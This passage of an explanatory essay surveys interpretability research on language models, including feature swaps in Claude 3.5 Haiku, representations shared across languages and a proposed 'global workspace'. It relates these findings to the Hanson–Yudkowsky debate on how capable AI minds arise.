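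*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. Because a single neuron often has several unrelated functions, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model that used 30 million features in place of its neurons. They used the copy to guess how the model reached an answer, then checked the guess by changing activity inside the original model. For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento.

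A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes similar tests across languages. By changing the same features in each language, the researchers could make the model, Haiku, give a synonym instead of an antonym, or work on "hot" instead of "small". Features specific to one language were mostly near the input and output, and the shared features were in between. Haiku also had more features shared between languages than smaller models did.

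*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different proportions of English and found features shared across languages even when no language dominated. This is evidence against the possibility that models only translate everything into English, which dominates most training text. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), disabling the parameters most important to all three languages tested made the model at least hundreds of times worse at predicting text. Disabling those specific to one language did more selective damage.

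This is good evidence that models reuse concepts, but Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warn that the examples they published are the successes, and that even these show only a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

### A shared workspace

Some neuroscientists think the brain's many specialised processes work separately but share a "global workspace", where a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude.

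For each word in a language model's vocabulary, researchers calculated the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. These patterns often revealed a step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the pattern for "spider" was active in the middle layers. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in two larger models and 54% in a smaller one.

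The researchers also tested whether different processes could use the same pattern. They asked the model for the capital, language and continent of France, and each time replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern in exactly the same way. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

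Much of what the model does bypasses these patterns. Asked for a famous author in the same language as a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez. When the team replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

In a broader test on 14 tasks, the team suppressed the ten most active patterns at each point in the text. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. It did much worse than an intact smaller model on multi-step reasoning, translation and sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell far less if it could write out its working.

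The workspace is small. About 25 patterns are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Working memory, the leading candidate for a general core in people, is also small.

But processes that share information don't necessarily share a mechanism for reasoning about it. The processes that look up capitals and languages might have nothing in common except that they read from the same place.

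Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only concepts with single-word names and doesn't show how those concepts fit together. They can't yet predict which tasks need the workspace, and they don't know how information gets into it. They also found no evidence that the rest of the model consists of neatly separated modules. Their main tests used Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

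They also don't know whether the workspace appears gradually or suddenly during training. Researchers could test this by repeating the swaps on copies of a model saved throughout its training. A sudden appearance might be an early sign of the jump that Ruthenis expected if a general core formed inside a language model.

### Simple designs and complicated minds

Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, which follows simple basic principles but produces intricate organisms. Similarly, a short training program can produce a network that contains rules for subtraction, experts for punctuation and concepts that work in several languages. The learned mind can therefore be complicated even when the architecture is simple.

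In the debate over AI, Yudkowsky was mainly talking about the architecture, as Byrnes and Cannell do when they describe the brain's learning algorithm. When Hanson said that there are millions of algorithms in a human head, he meant what a mind contains after learning. Trained networks fit both descriptions, so their narrow rules for arithmetic don't refute Yudkowsky's view that a general method can produce most of a mind's abilities, and their shared workspace doesn't refute Hanson's view that a capable mind has many parts.

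Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagree about how AI gets those parts. Hanson expected people to collect most of them, but nobody wrote the subtraction rules or planned the workspace. Yudkowsky expected a better general method to put one team far ahead. Studies of trained networks can't show whether such a method remains undiscovered, because they only examine what networks have learned through existing methods.
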